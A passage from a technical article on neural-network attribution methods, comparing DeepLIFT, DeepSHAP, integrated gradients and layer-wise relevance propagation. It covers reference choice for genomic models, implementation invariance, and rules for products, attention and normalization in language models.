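Chen and colleagues proved that attributing first is correct for Shapley values. In their definition, when a feature is absent, its value comes from a reference. The worth of a set of present features is the network's average output over all the references, so the Shapley value of feature i is

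average over orders of [average over references of (output with i − output without i)]

Both operations are averages, so they can change places:

average over references of [average over orders of (output with i − output without i)]

The expression in brackets is now the Shapley value for a single reference, which completes the proof.

The theorem depends on this definition of absence. The definition replaces absent features without regard to the present ones, so it can combine one person's age with another person's blood pressure. The alternative is to draw the absent values from people who resemble the person on the present features. Chen and colleagues prefer their own definition because the alternative can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The alternative is also much harder to estimate.

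The theorem also concerns exact Shapley values. DeepLIFT approximates them with a bias that averaging over more references doesn't remove. Chen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for speed.

They found that 1,000 references gave consistent scores, but many users choose fewer. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used 40 random training samples to explain a network that detects depression from brain recordings, and cautions that the scores may still depend on the sample. For independently drawn references, random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 40 to 1,000 would cut it to a fifth. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation with different samples to see whether it changes.

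An average can also hide disagreement between references. A feature that scores 3 against half of the references and −3 against the other half averages zero, the same as a feature the network ignores. DeepSHAP already computes the separate scores, and their spread would distinguish the two cases.

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) still uses the older shortcut of approximating Shapley values by running DeepLIFT with the dataset average as its single reference, and describes the choice of reference as heuristic.

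### References for DNA

A DNA sequence has no obvious equivalent of a black image, because every position must contain one of four letters. Networks usually receive each position in one-hot coding, as four numbers that stand for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results with two kinds of reference. One fills every position with the background frequencies of the letters, which were (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) in their simulated data. The other is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence, with the scores averaged over the copies. Each position in a shuffled copy holds a single letter, as in a real sequence, while the first reference puts a mixture of all four letters at every position.

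With one-hot coding, if the sequence has an A where the reference has a C, the number for A rises from 0 to 1 and the number for C falls from 1 to 0. The effect of the substitution is therefore the multiplier for A minus the multiplier for C, not the multiplier for A alone. The tangermeme package does this subtraction automatically.

The following example shows why it matters. Suppose a linear network gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to A, C, G and T at some position, and the sequence has an A there. Now add 5 to all four weights and subtract 5 from the bias. Exactly one of the four numbers is 1 in any real sequence, so the network's predictions for real DNA stay the same. The position's total score should stay the same too:

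| Reference at this position | Score with original weights | Score with 5 added to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Background frequencies | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 for every letter | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All zeros | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The all-zeros reference is the only one whose four numbers at each position don't add up to 1, so the score depends on how the network treats inputs that can't occur in real DNA.

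Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, traced much of the noise in gradient scores to this cause. Training constrains a network only on inputs whose four numbers sum to 1, so its slope in other directions is partly random. Their correction subtracts the four letters' average score from each letter's score. In the last row of the table, this would change both 0.5 and 5.5 to 0.25.

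Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on four gradient methods, including integrated gradients with an all-zeros reference, but not on DeepLIFT. On artificial sequences with known patterns, it consistently brought the scores closer to the true patterns. The argument also applies to DeepLIFT when the reference is all zeros. If the reference's four numbers at each position sum to 1, adding the four contributions there gives scores that need no further correction in a linear network.

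Shuffling has become the usual way to make references. Most studies use a dinucleotide shuffle, which rearranges the sequence but keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring letters. This breaks up the patterns that proteins recognise but preserves the number of places where a C comes right before a G. These places matter because cells can attach a chemical mark called a methyl group to the C.

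When the references are shuffled copies of the sequence, the scores reflect the effect of the letters' order, beyond that of their composition. If a network responded only to the proportion of G and C, its output would be the same for the sequence and every shuffled copy, and the scores would sum to zero. A user could then miss that the network was responding to that proportion.

A single shuffled copy of the input sequence is not enough for reliable scores. The tangermeme tutorial uses a random sequence that contains the same protein-binding pattern twice. With one copy as the reference, some letters in the second occurrence scored zero because the reference had the same letters in those positions. As the number of copies rose from 1 to 50, the scores for the two occurrences became more alike, and each additional copy made less difference. According to the tutorial, users should also keep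 the same shuffled copies when comparing scores for different outputs of a network.

### What genomics studies use now

In *Tangermeme*, Schreiber (2026) describes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as "widely used" in genomics. Many recent studies use 20 dinucleotide-shuffled copies of each sequence as references. *ChromBPNet*, which predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins, averages DeepLIFT scores over 20 such copies. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) do the same. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* (2025) uses 100 copies. Some studies adopt the choice of reference along with the software. For example, *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) ran ChromBPNet's interpretation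 command.

Kathail, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction*, used 32 real sequences as references. To ensure low expression, they chose sequences with no transcription start site, the point where a cell begins to copy a gene. Their scores therefore explain why a gene is more active than DNA with no start site. Unlike shuffled copies, these references can differ in composition from the sequence being explained, so the scores can also reflect composition.

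Some papers still use an all-zeros reference. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* (2024) used one with DeepSHAP and interpreted it as a sequence of unknown letters. That interpretation is only safe if the training data contained enough unknown letters for the network to learn a sensible response to them.

Some researchers deliberately use the fact that positions score zero where the input matches the reference. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) gives its network inputs with masked stretches that carry no information. Its references keep those stretches unchanged and shuffle the rest, so the masked stretches score zero. The tangermeme tutorial similarly shuffles only the region around one pattern. The scores then show what that region adds while the rest of the sequence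 stays the same, and the zeros elsewhere don't measure importance.

A standard reference, such as a shuffled sequence, can fail when the network also receives a second input. In *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* (2026), the network receives the DNA sequence and its methylation (where the methyl groups are). Shuffling the sequence moved the sites that can carry methyl groups, and the methylation scores developed spikes that were probably spurious. The study then explained the two inputs separately. For methylation, it kept the sequence fixed and used a uniform level of 0.95 as the reference, which represents inactive DNA in most places. Both this study and the plant study used methods related to DeepLIFT that average gradients.

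### Objections to choosing a reference

Critics object that many references look nothing like the training data. A network's output on a black image or an all-zeros sequence may be an accident of training, but DeepLIFT treats it as a meaningful baseline and subtracts it from the prediction. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, rejects a zero vector for this reason. It also rejects the dataset average, which tends to favour the most common class. Instead, it uses tissue from the opposite class, so the references for a slide with a tumour are patches from slides without one.

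Using real examples as references answers this objection well, particularly for DeepLIFT. The Rescale rule runs the network only on the input and the reference, so if both are real, both runs use realistic data. Integrated gradients also runs the network on blends of the two, which may not be realistic.

Even a real sample can be an inadequate reference. A healthy scan from another patient differs from the scan of interest in anatomy and brightness as well as in disease, and all these differences can receive scores. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared such generic normal samples with counterfactuals, which are generated for each input to show what it would look like if it were normal. The counterfactuals consistently gave better attributions. This is one of the few direct comparisons of references, but it used methods related to integrated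 gradients, so it is indirect evidence about DeepLIFT. Generating counterfactuals also requires a second model, whose mistakes would appear in the explanation as differences between the input and the reference.

Chen and colleagues recommend references that resemble the person, while the tissue study recommends references from the opposite class. These recommendations are compatible because a good reference matches the input in what the user wants to hold fixed and differs in what the user wants explained. A reference that matches too closely may fall in the same flat region as the input, in which case DeepLIFT will give zeros, as the gradient does.

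A second objection is that many domains have no neutral reference. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses zero by default because people typically consider it neutral. This is reasonable for the benchmark's artificial models, whose correct scores it also calculates relative to zero. In a medical table, however, an age of zero means a newborn, or a person of average age if the developers have subtracted the mean. The same default can therefore compare a patient with either one, depending on a preprocessing step that the user may not know about. Language has a similar problem, since even a special masking token is an input that has its own effects.

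*Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) reports that genetics has no consensus or established guideline on how to choose a reference. The best reply is that a contrastive question can use any reference that someone has a reason to ask about, even if it isn't neutral. This works well for the older man, because both comparison groups make sense for him. It helps less when a biologist wants to know what a network has learned in general. The biologist can try several plausible references and put more trust in patterns that score highly with all of them.

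A reference can also be chosen to make a model look better than it is. A lender whose model penalises applicants from certain districts could compare each applicant only with others from the same district, which would give the district a score of exactly zero. Every score would be correct and summation-to-delta would hold, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Publishing the reference lets readers see how the comparison was made, and choosing the reference before looking at any scores makes this manipulation harder. An auditor can also recompute the scores with a different group.

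Experiments can't fully settle which reference is best. The tangermeme tutorial expresses doubt that anyone knows the best one for DNA, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate references. A common test of attributions replaces the highest-scoring features and measures how much the output changes, but the replacement values are themselves a reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows how much these values matter for image classifiers. It proves that, for a linear model, gradient×input, integrated gradients and two other methods get the best possible score on this test when the replacement value is zero. When the replacement is uniform noise, different methods are optimal.

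## DeepLIFT compared with integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues presented at the same 2017 conference as DeepLIFT, is the most similar method to DeepLIFT. The two can use the same reference input and divide the same output difference among the input features, yet give different scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is two years older and has no explicit reference. For some networks, the methods' formulas are the same.

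### One layer

Integrated gradients moves every feature at a steady rate from its reference value to its actual value and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = Δxᵢ · (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ over the points x⁰ + α(x − x⁰), for α from 0 to 1)

For a single unit y = f(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features, the pre-activation at each point is z⁰ + αΔz. The gradient there is wᵢ f′(z⁰ + αΔz). The weight is constant, so we only need the average of f′ between z⁰ and z, which is the total change in f divided by the distance:

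IGᵢ = wᵢΔxᵢ · [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

This is exactly the Rescale contribution. If z equals z⁰, the average is f′(z⁰), which DeepLIFT also uses in that case.

The equality extends to any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because both methods add up the contributions from the hidden units in the same way. The earlier worked example is one such network. Its first ReLU is active for the last three quarters of the path, so the ReLU's average slope is 0.75. Integrated gradients therefore gives contributions of 5 and 2, the same as DeepLIFT. The min network also has this form, which is why both methods gave all the credit to the smaller input.

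Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) give a longer proof of the single-layer result in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* and describe the Rescale rule as a layer-wise version of integrated gradients. The averaging argument above works for a ReLU without a smooth approximation, because the ReLU's single bend doesn't affect the average.

### Several layers

At each layer, DeepLIFT gives the scores that integrated gradients would give if that layer were the whole network. This amounts to assuming that the layer's inputs move in a straight line from their reference activations to their actual ones. In integrated gradients, the network's input features move in a straight line, but the hidden units usually don't.

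Take the network

g = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

on the input (3, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference. As the features move along the straight line, the units take these values:

| Fraction of the path | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
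| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second hidden unit rises from the start of the path, but the first stays at 0 until x₁ passes 1, so the output ReLU is off for the first half. In the second half, the gradients are 1 and −1, so integrated gradients gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 to x₂.

DeepLIFT uses only the first and last rows. If (h₁, h₂) moved in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), h₁ would always be twice h₂ and the output ReLU would stay on, so that ReLU's multiplier is 1. The first hidden ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The contributions are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both methods' scores sum to the output of 1, but DeepLIFT's are further apart.

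DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would agree here if the hidden activations moved in a straight line as the input moved from the reference to its actual value. In a deep network, many ReLUs cross their thresholds at different points along the way, which bends the activations' path. The difference between the two methods can still be small, and Ancona and colleagues treat DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients.

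### One function, two networks

A second network computes the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal, so the two networks give the same output. If x₁ is below 1, both output 0. The networks also have the same architecture and weights, and differ only in the location of a bias of −1.

In f, the hidden activations do move in a straight line, from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The output unit's pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5:

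| Network | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this pair of networks to show that DeepLIFT violates an axiom they call implementation invariance, which requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. They had made the argument a year earlier with a different pair, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only the function's gradients, which don't depend on how a network computes the function.

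Because of this violation, DeepLIFT can also give nonzero scores to features that have no effect on the output. Suppose a larger network contains both f and g and outputs f − g, which is 0 for every input. By the linear rule, DeepLIFT subtracts one set of contributions from the other and gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5, which correctly sum to zero.

This also limits the favourable verdict that Deng and colleagues gave the Rescale rule in 2023. They list it among the methods that satisfy three principles of faithful attribution, one of which is that no variable receives credit for an effect it takes no part in. Their theorem about Rescale covers one layer at a time. The inputs have no effect on the output of the network f − g, so the verdict can't hold for whole networks.

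The RevealCancel rule passes this particular test, with 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. It fails others. The earlier example with three features that are each 0 or 1 shows this, because a network can combine the features in any order:

| Network | DeepLIFT contributions of a, b and c | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(a + b − 1) + c − 1) | ¼, ¼, ½ | ⅓ each |
| ReLU(a + ReLU(b + c − 1) − 1) | ½, ¼, ¼ | ⅓ each |
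| ReLU(a + b + c − 2) | ⅓ each | ⅓ each |

All three networks compute the same function when the features are between 0 and 1. The scores are for the input (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zeros. Rescale and RevealCancel give the same scores here because all the changes are positive. The highest score goes to whichever feature skips the first layer.

### Where the chain rule fails

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. Ordinary derivatives obey it, so multiplying them through the hidden layers gives the same answer as differentiating the function directly. DeepLIFT uses slopes between two separate points, which the paper calls discrete gradients, and the paper states that the chain rule doesn't hold for these in general. It expresses this as an inequality. With g as the input of a system, h as an intermediate value and f as the output, it says that Δf/Δg differs from

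(Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg)

But Δh cancels, so the two sides are always equal unless a denominator is zero. For a chain of single numbers, slopes between two points multiply exactly. For example, let h = ReLU(x − 1) and y = ReLU(h − 1), and let x go from 0 to 3. Then h rises from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 1, so the slopes are 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/3, which is also the slope of y against x.

No network with a single input feature can show a violation of implementation invariance, whatever its hidden layers. Summation-to-delta requires that feature's contribution to be Δy, which is the same for every implementation.

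The conclusion is still right, but the failure occurs only when units have several inputs. The slope of such a unit with respect to one input depends on the values of the others. In g, the output ReLU is on or off depending on whether h₁ exceeds h₂, and their endpoint values alone don't determine the order in which they changed. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point of the path and then averages the products. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinear function separately and then multiplies the averages, which loses the information about which units were active at the same time.

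This also explains why Shrikumar and colleagues could adopt a chain rule for multipliers without contradiction. Their rule keeps the total correct for any choice of hidden units, but the way the total is divided among the features can still depend on that choice.

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) attributes the violation more broadly to DeepLIFT modifying a network's operations according to its activation functions. These modifications can't cause the violation on their own, because DeepLIFT also makes them in networks with one hidden layer and a linear output. There it equals integrated gradients and so gives equivalent networks the same scores.

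### How much the axiom should count

The case for implementation invariance starts from the question people usually ask, which is how much each feature contributed to an output. That question doesn't concern a hidden bias. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, warn that without implementation invariance, scores may carry information about the architecture, and *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that they may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure.

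Sundararajan and colleagues add that several sets of parameters may give a network the same function, and that training may arrive at any of them depending on how it started. The networks f and g are an example. However, the most familiar ways to change the parameters without changing the function don't change DeepLIFT's scores either. One is to reorder the units in a layer. Another is to double all the weights and the bias that enter a ReLU and halve the weights that leave it. The scores stay the same in this case because the ReLU's multiplier doesn't change and the factors of 2 and ½ cancel.

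Two separately trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function, so users will seldom see a literal violation of implementation invariance. The axiom matters more when they compare explanations. If a laboratory retrains a model and a feature's integrated-gradients score changes by more than numerical error, the function must have changed. A change in the DeepLIFT score could come from a change in the function or only from a change in how the network computes it.

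One can reply that an explanation of a network should depend on the computation the network performs. If two students reach the same answer by different methods, a teacher who wants to know how they got there needs two explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network". The axiom also doesn't apply to some questions, such as what a particular hidden unit contributed. That question is about one implementation, and an equivalent network may have no such unit.

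This reply is strong for hidden units but weak for features. In the first network of the three-feature table, the contributions of ½ each from the hidden unit and c are informative because they describe how the network combined its inputs. DeepLIFT's feature scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ depend on these internal steps but don't show them. A reader who sees only the feature scores will probably conclude that c mattered more than a, although swapping the two features never changes the output.

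A method can satisfy the axiom and still give poor scores. Gradient×input satisfies it, but for both f and g it gives scores of 3 and −1, which sum to 2 although the output rose by 1. Shapley values also satisfy it, and they differ from integrated gradients for the minimum of two numbers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later papers found counterexamples to the original argument that only methods of the integrated-gradients type satisfy a short list of axioms. They prove new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms.

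Integrated gradients can also depend on the implementation in practice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that its scores don't exist for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), because the function has no gradient anywhere on the path. Software will return scores anyway. If the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, it gives all the credit to x₂ when the network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and all of it to x₁ when the network computes the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

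### The price of invariance

Integrated gradients needs the gradient at many points along the path, while DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls were usually enough to approximate the average within 5 per cent. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

With too few points, the estimated scores for the network f are inaccurate. If we take the gradient at five evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input, the output ReLU is on at three of them. The estimated scores are then 1.8 and −0.6 instead of 1.5 and −0.5, and they sum to 1.2 instead of 1. With 25 points, the sum is 1.04.

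For a single explanation, modern hardware can compute a few hundred gradients quickly, especially since the points can share a batch. The amount of computation grows rapidly with many inputs and references. With 20 shuffled references for each DNA sequence and 50 points on each path, integrated gradients takes 1,000 gradient calls per sequence, while DeepLIFT takes the equivalent of 20 backward passes. This difference is a good reason to prefer DeepLIFT for surveying a whole genome, but not for explaining a single medical decision.

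Integrated gradients is easier to set up than DeepLIFT or LRP because it needs only the network's ordinary gradients. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* called this its primary advantage over the other two. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) similarly criticizes rule-based methods in general for needing a custom module for each component of a network. Overriding gradients, as Ancona and colleagues proposed, removes much of this work for DeepLIFT.

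### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes a quantity called relevance backwards through the network. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their terms in its pre-activation. Under the epsilon rule, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the pre-activation of unit j, including its bias, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. The small number ε prevents division by a value near zero. It also absorbs a little relevance at each unit, so ε is assumed to be negligible in the calculation below.

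For the earlier worked network at (2, 1), the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the hidden units receive relevances of 6 and −1. The terms in the first unit's pre-activation are 2, 2 and a bias of −1, and those in the second are −2, 1 and a bias of 2. The relevance divides as follows:

| Route | x₁ | x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Second hidden unit | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | −4 |

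The scores of 6 and 3 are the same as those of gradient×input, and Shrikumar and colleagues showed why in 2016. LRP divides a unit's relevance by its pre-activation when passing it back, but that relevance already contains the unit's activation as a factor. For an active ReLU, the activation and pre-activation are equal and cancel, which leaves each feature's value times the weights along the active routes. They state the result for all piecewise linear functions, which is too broad. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its output divided by its input is 0.5, while its slope is 0.

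Ancona and colleagues show that the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, like DeepLIFT, multiplies each feature by a modified derivative. But the epsilon rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with f(z)/z, which doesn't involve a reference.

For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative. The epsilon rule therefore equals gradient×input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, with or without biases, and it has the same problems with saturation and thresholds.

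LRP equals DeepLIFT if the reference input z⁰ and reference output f(z⁰) are zero at every unit, because the Rescale slope is then f(z)/z, the same as LRP's. This holds when the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, as with tanh. At z = 2, tanh outputs about 0.96, so both methods use a slope of 0.48, although the derivative has fallen to 0.07. LRP therefore handles saturation just as well as DeepLIFT in a bias-free tanh network. In a bias-free ReLU network, both reduce to gradient×input.

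A sigmoid breaks the condition because its value at zero is 0.5. At z = 0.01, LRP's ratio of output to input is 0.5025/0.01, or about 50, and at z = −0.01 it is about −50. DeepLIFT with z⁰ = 0 subtracts the 0.5 first and gets a slope of 0.25 at both points. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoids. They suspected that the cause was these large ratios, which concentrate the scores on a few features.

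Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different attributions for f and g, but this depends on how LRP treats biases. If the denominators leave out the biases, so that the features absorb the biases' share, LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT: 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g. If the denominators include the biases, as in the epsilon rule above, LRP is equivalent to gradient×input and gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

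LRP also has rules that separate positive from negative terms, and the equivalences above don't cover them. The alpha-beta rule gives the positive terms one fixed multiple of a unit's relevance and the negative terms another. RevealCancel also separates the terms, but it calculates how much each group changed the unit's output instead of using fixed multiples. Deng and colleagues prove that the alpha-beta rule, because its multiples are fixed, can credit a positive term with an interaction that involves only negative ones.

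## Products, attention and language models

Many networks multiply activations together. LSTM units, which give a recurrent network its memory, multiply stored values by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a value passes through. Language models multiply activations in their attention layers.

Neither the linear rule nor the Rescale rule applies to a product a·b. The linear rule requires a fixed weight, but both factors can differ between the reference and the input. The Rescale rule requires a function of one input, and a product has two. Software that overrides only the slopes of nonlinear functions still uses the product's ordinary derivative, so the contributions may not add up to the difference between the output and its reference value.

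Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with this function:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

When the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (3, 2), the factors a and b both rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. The derivative of the product with respect to each factor is the other factor's value at the actual input, which is 2. The contributions are therefore 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂. They sum to 8, twice the change in the output.

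Expanding the product shows where the excess comes from:

Δ(ab) = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The last term, ΔaΔb, is the part of the change that occurs only because both factors changed. Multiplying each factor's change by the derivative gives bΔa for the first factor and aΔb for the second. Both include all of ΔaΔb, so their sum counts it twice.

Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a rule in 2016 that avoids this. It divides the joint term equally:

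Δ(ab) = Δa · (b⁰ + Δb/2) + Δb · (a⁰ + Δa/2)

Each factor's multiplier is the midpoint between the other factor's reference and input values. In the example both midpoints are 1, so x₁ and x₂ contribute 2 each, which adds up to the correct total.

The 2016 paper calls these multipliers "viable choices", and others would also give the right total. Assigning the whole joint term to one factor would give contributions of 4 and 0, or 0 and 4. The midpoint rule averages these, so it gives the Shapley values of the two factors. Integrated gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, because the second factor is already fairly large while the first is rising. On the method's straight path, the second factor rises from the start and the first only after a third of the way.

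The ordinary derivative can also miss a change completely. Suppose a gate is 1 and the value it multiplies is 2 on the reference, and both are 0 on the input. The output falls from 2 to 0, but the derivative with respect to each factor at the input is the other factor's value, which is 0. The midpoint rule gives each factor a contribution of −1.

Ancona and colleagues saw the failure in an LSTM that classified film reviews. DeepLIFT's scores had closely matched those from integrated gradients on their other tasks, but on this one DeepLIFT's scores diverged and were not meaningful. Shrikumar and colleagues had expected DeepLIFT to work especially well on gated networks. The experiment doesn't refute this, because Ancona and colleagues tested the modified-gradient version, which has no midpoint rule.

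### From gates to attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which rely on attention. Each position in the text has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention works in three steps:

1. Multiply one position's query by the key of every position it can read, which gives a score for each.
2. Apply a softmax to the scores, which gives positive weights that sum to 1.
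3. Multiply each position's value by its weight and add up the results.

If the text changes, the queries, keys, weights and values can all change at once. The first and third steps therefore need a product rule, and the second needs a rule for a function in which every output depends on every input.

DeltaTrace, an October 2026 method by Liang and colleagues, applies slopes between two runs to language models. It uses the Rescale slopes for single-input functions. For products, it uses the midpoint rule, multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the value rises from 2 to 4, the product rises by 2.6. The weight contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 of this, and the value contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

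The softmax rule starts from the logarithm of each weight pᵢ, which is its score zᵢ minus a quantity A shared by all the weights. The change in the logarithm is therefore Δzᵢ − ΔA. To convert it into a change in the weight itself, DeltaTrace multiplies by

ℓᵢ = Δpᵢ / Δ(ln pᵢ)

This number is the logarithmic mean of the weight's two values, and it lies between them. If the weight didn't change, ℓᵢ is simply the weight. Since the weights sum to 1 in both runs, their changes must sum to zero, which determines ΔA:

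Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ · (Δzᵢ − ΔA), where ΔA = Σⱼ ℓⱼΔzⱼ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ

Suppose two scores are equal on the reference, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. On the input, the first score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.197, and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The calculation is:

| Quantity | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 2.197 | 0 |
| Change in weight | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Change in log-weight | 0.588 | −1.609 |
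| Logarithmic mean ℓ | 0.681 | 0.249 |

ΔA is 0.681 × 2.197 / (0.681 + 0.249), or about 1.609. The rule gives 0.681 × (2.197 − 1.609) = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.249 × (0 − 1.609) = −0.4 for the second, which match the actual changes in the weights.

At the input, the ordinary derivative of the first weight with respect to its score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Multiplying this by the change in score gives a rise of only 0.198, about half the actual rise. With two positions, a softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the scores, and DeltaTrace's rule is the Rescale rule for that sigmoid.

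With three or more positions, the total no longer determines how it is divided among the scores. Suppose three scores change from 0, 0 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, so that the third weight falls from a third to almost nothing. DeltaTrace's rule attributes 0.312 of the fall to the first score and 0.022 to the second. Integrated gradients, applied to the softmax alone, attributes 0.264 and 0.070. Liang and colleagues prove that their rule gives the right total, but the proof doesn't show that its division is better than others with the same total.

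### Normalization and the complete backward pass

Transformers also rescale activations repeatedly. RMS normalization, which is used in the Qwen models that Liang and colleagues tested, divides a list of activations by its root mean square, r. It then multiplies the results by learned weights. A change in one activation changes r and so affects every output.

If two activations go from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and we ignore the learned weights, r rises from 1 to about 2.236 and the outputs go from (1, 1) to about (1.342, 0.447). The second output falls by 0.553 although the second activation hasn't changed. Some methods treat r as a constant in the backward pass. With r fixed at 2.236, the first activation would appear to raise the first output by 0.894 and have no effect on the second. DeltaTrace treats normalization as a product of the activation and 1/r, and its rule also covers the change in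 r. It correctly attributes to the first activation both the 0.342 rise in the first output and the 0.553 fall in the second.

Other layers need only combinations of these rules. Gated layers use the product rule for the gate and the Rescale slope for the function that produces the gate's value. Qwen3.5-9B replaces some of its attention with a memory that it updates token by token through gates. For this memory, DeltaTrace computes the changes in two orders and averages the resulting slopes.

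Every rule accounts exactly for the change in its own operation, so the contributions of all the tokens sum to the change in the output, which here is the log-probability of a fixed response. The proof is the same as for DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta property. A positive score means that a token supports the response in this comparison, and users can add the scores of a sentence's tokens to score the sentence.

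### DeltaTrace on Qwen models

Liang and colleagues made their reference prompts by replacing the tokens they wanted to explain with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops. They left the rest of the prompt and the response unchanged. They used 1,243 examples. In 1,000 of these, the model had to retrieve facts from long texts or follow chains of variable assignments. The other 243 were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts.

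DeltaTrace was compared on Qwen3-8B with six other methods, including FlashTrace, a recent method for long responses, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. One test masks the highest-scoring tokens first, in 20 steps, and tracks the log-probability of the response. The RISE score measures the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. The other test measures recall, the share of the annotated evidence that appears among the highest-scoring tokens.

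DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks. It lost on the three multi-query tasks, which ask for two, four or eight facts at once:

| Task | RISE, DeltaTrace | RISE, best other method | Recall, DeltaTrace | Recall, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two queries | 0.072 | 0.068 | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| Four queries | 0.145 | 0.113 | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Eight queries | 0.429 | 0.352 | 13.6% | 7.7% |
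| Eight values for one query | 0.116 | 0.183 | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HotpotQA | 0.028 | 0.033 | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| MATH | 0.232 | 0.349 | – | – |

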